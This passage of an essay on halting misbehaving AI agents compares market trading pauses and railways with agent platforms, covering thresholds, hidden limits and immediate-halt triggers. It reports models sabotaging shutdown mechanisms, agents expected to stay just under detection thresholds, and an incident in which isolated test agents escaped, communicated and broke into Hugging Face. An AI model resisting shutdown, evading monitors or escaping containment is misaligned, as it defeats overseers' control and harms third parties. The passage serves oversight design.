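Most agents have no such number. A research agent might properly read ten web pages for one question and a thousand for the next. AgentCity's limit of 40 tool calls might be generous for booking a hotel and far too low for repairing a large program. The platform could set a different limit for each kind of task, but it would then have less experience to base each limit on.

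Comparing an agent with its own past work, as AgentCity does, only partly solves this. An agent that has processed 20 invoices may look abnormal when asked to write a sales letter. An agent that goes wrong slowly may look normal, because each bad output shifts the average used to assess the next one. The moving reference price had the same weakness in June 2024, when it let Berkshire Hathaway's shares climb far above their real value.

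Waiting also does less for an agent than for a market. A trading pause gathers new orders for the reopening auction, and Toyota's nine-minute delay in March 2020 got sellers a better price. If an AI travel agent stops for nine minutes, it uses up almost a third of a 30-minute hotel hold without attracting better offers. The wait is useful only if someone investigates the alarm or repairs a fault in the meantime.

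The market comparison works better when agents compete for the same thing, such as computing time, because a platform could collect their bids during a pause and restart with an auction. Reid and colleagues suggest prices, quotas or rationing for shared resources, and these could also control how quickly agents return. But an auction can't be used to decide when to restart a thousand agents doing unrelated work.

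Agents also lack a common authority. In the US stock market, the listing exchange normally decides when trading in a security resumes everywhere. A halted agent may have partners on several platforms in different countries. Its platform can restart its own agents in order but can only ask the other platforms to wait. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, no central body can enforce a shutdown across all these platforms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that dealing with failures that build up across many agents will require measures no single party can carry out.

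Unlike a share in a trading pause, an agent may resist being halted. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In more realistic tests without that pressure, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. A platform therefore needs controls the agent can't change, such as the power to cancel the agent's passwords or cut its connections.

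The risk of evasion also makes it harder to decide whether to publish the limits. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want some triggers to be hidden and changeable. Reid and colleagues also favour secrecy for limits on shared resources. In the stock market, by contrast, everyone can see the bands, and traders learned to quote within them after the exchanges narrowed them at the open. Secret limits would prevent honest operators from adapting this way. A platform could publish its ordinary activity limits and hide only those meant to catch deliberate attacks.

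A railway, one of Perez's other comparisons, fits some of these problems better. Stopping one train affects others across the network, so the operator has to coordinate the stop and the restart. The operator needs to know where each train can safely stop and which others depend on it, but doesn't need a common price. An agent platform needs the same information about its agents.

### When a missed halt costs more

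In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

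An early halt would have delayed a test but done little other harm, because no customers were waiting for the agents' work. The baseline was also unusually clear, because isolated agents should exchange no messages, and these exchanged more than 70,000. A limit of zero messages would probably have caused few false alarms.

Frequent false halts can be worth accepting in such a test. Suppose a halt costs $1,000 and would prevent $10 million of damage if the danger were real. The halting threshold is then a one-in-10,000 chance of real danger, so the operator would break even with 9,999 false halts for every justified one. The same threshold would be too low for the shop's payment agent, where a false halt costs more and a runaway loop does far less damage.

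Several of the eight steps could also make a fast attack worse. A one-minute check gives the agents another minute to act, and a cap on their activity doesn't help if a single message can leak a password. Letting an agent finish its current step might complete the break-in, and a status message could warn the other agents to hide what they were doing.

A platform therefore needs a short list of events that trigger an immediate halt without confirmation, such as an agent leaving its restricted area, disabling a monitor or sending out passwords. It can investigate afterwards and restart the agent if the alarm was false. Events on the list get no second check before the halt, so the list should contain only those that are rare in normal work and could quickly cause serious harm.

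An immediate halt must also stop any work the agent has passed to others. Tomašev and colleagues want platforms to track such tasks so that an overseer can stop them too. Otherwise, the platform might shut down the agent that began an attack while its helpers carried on.
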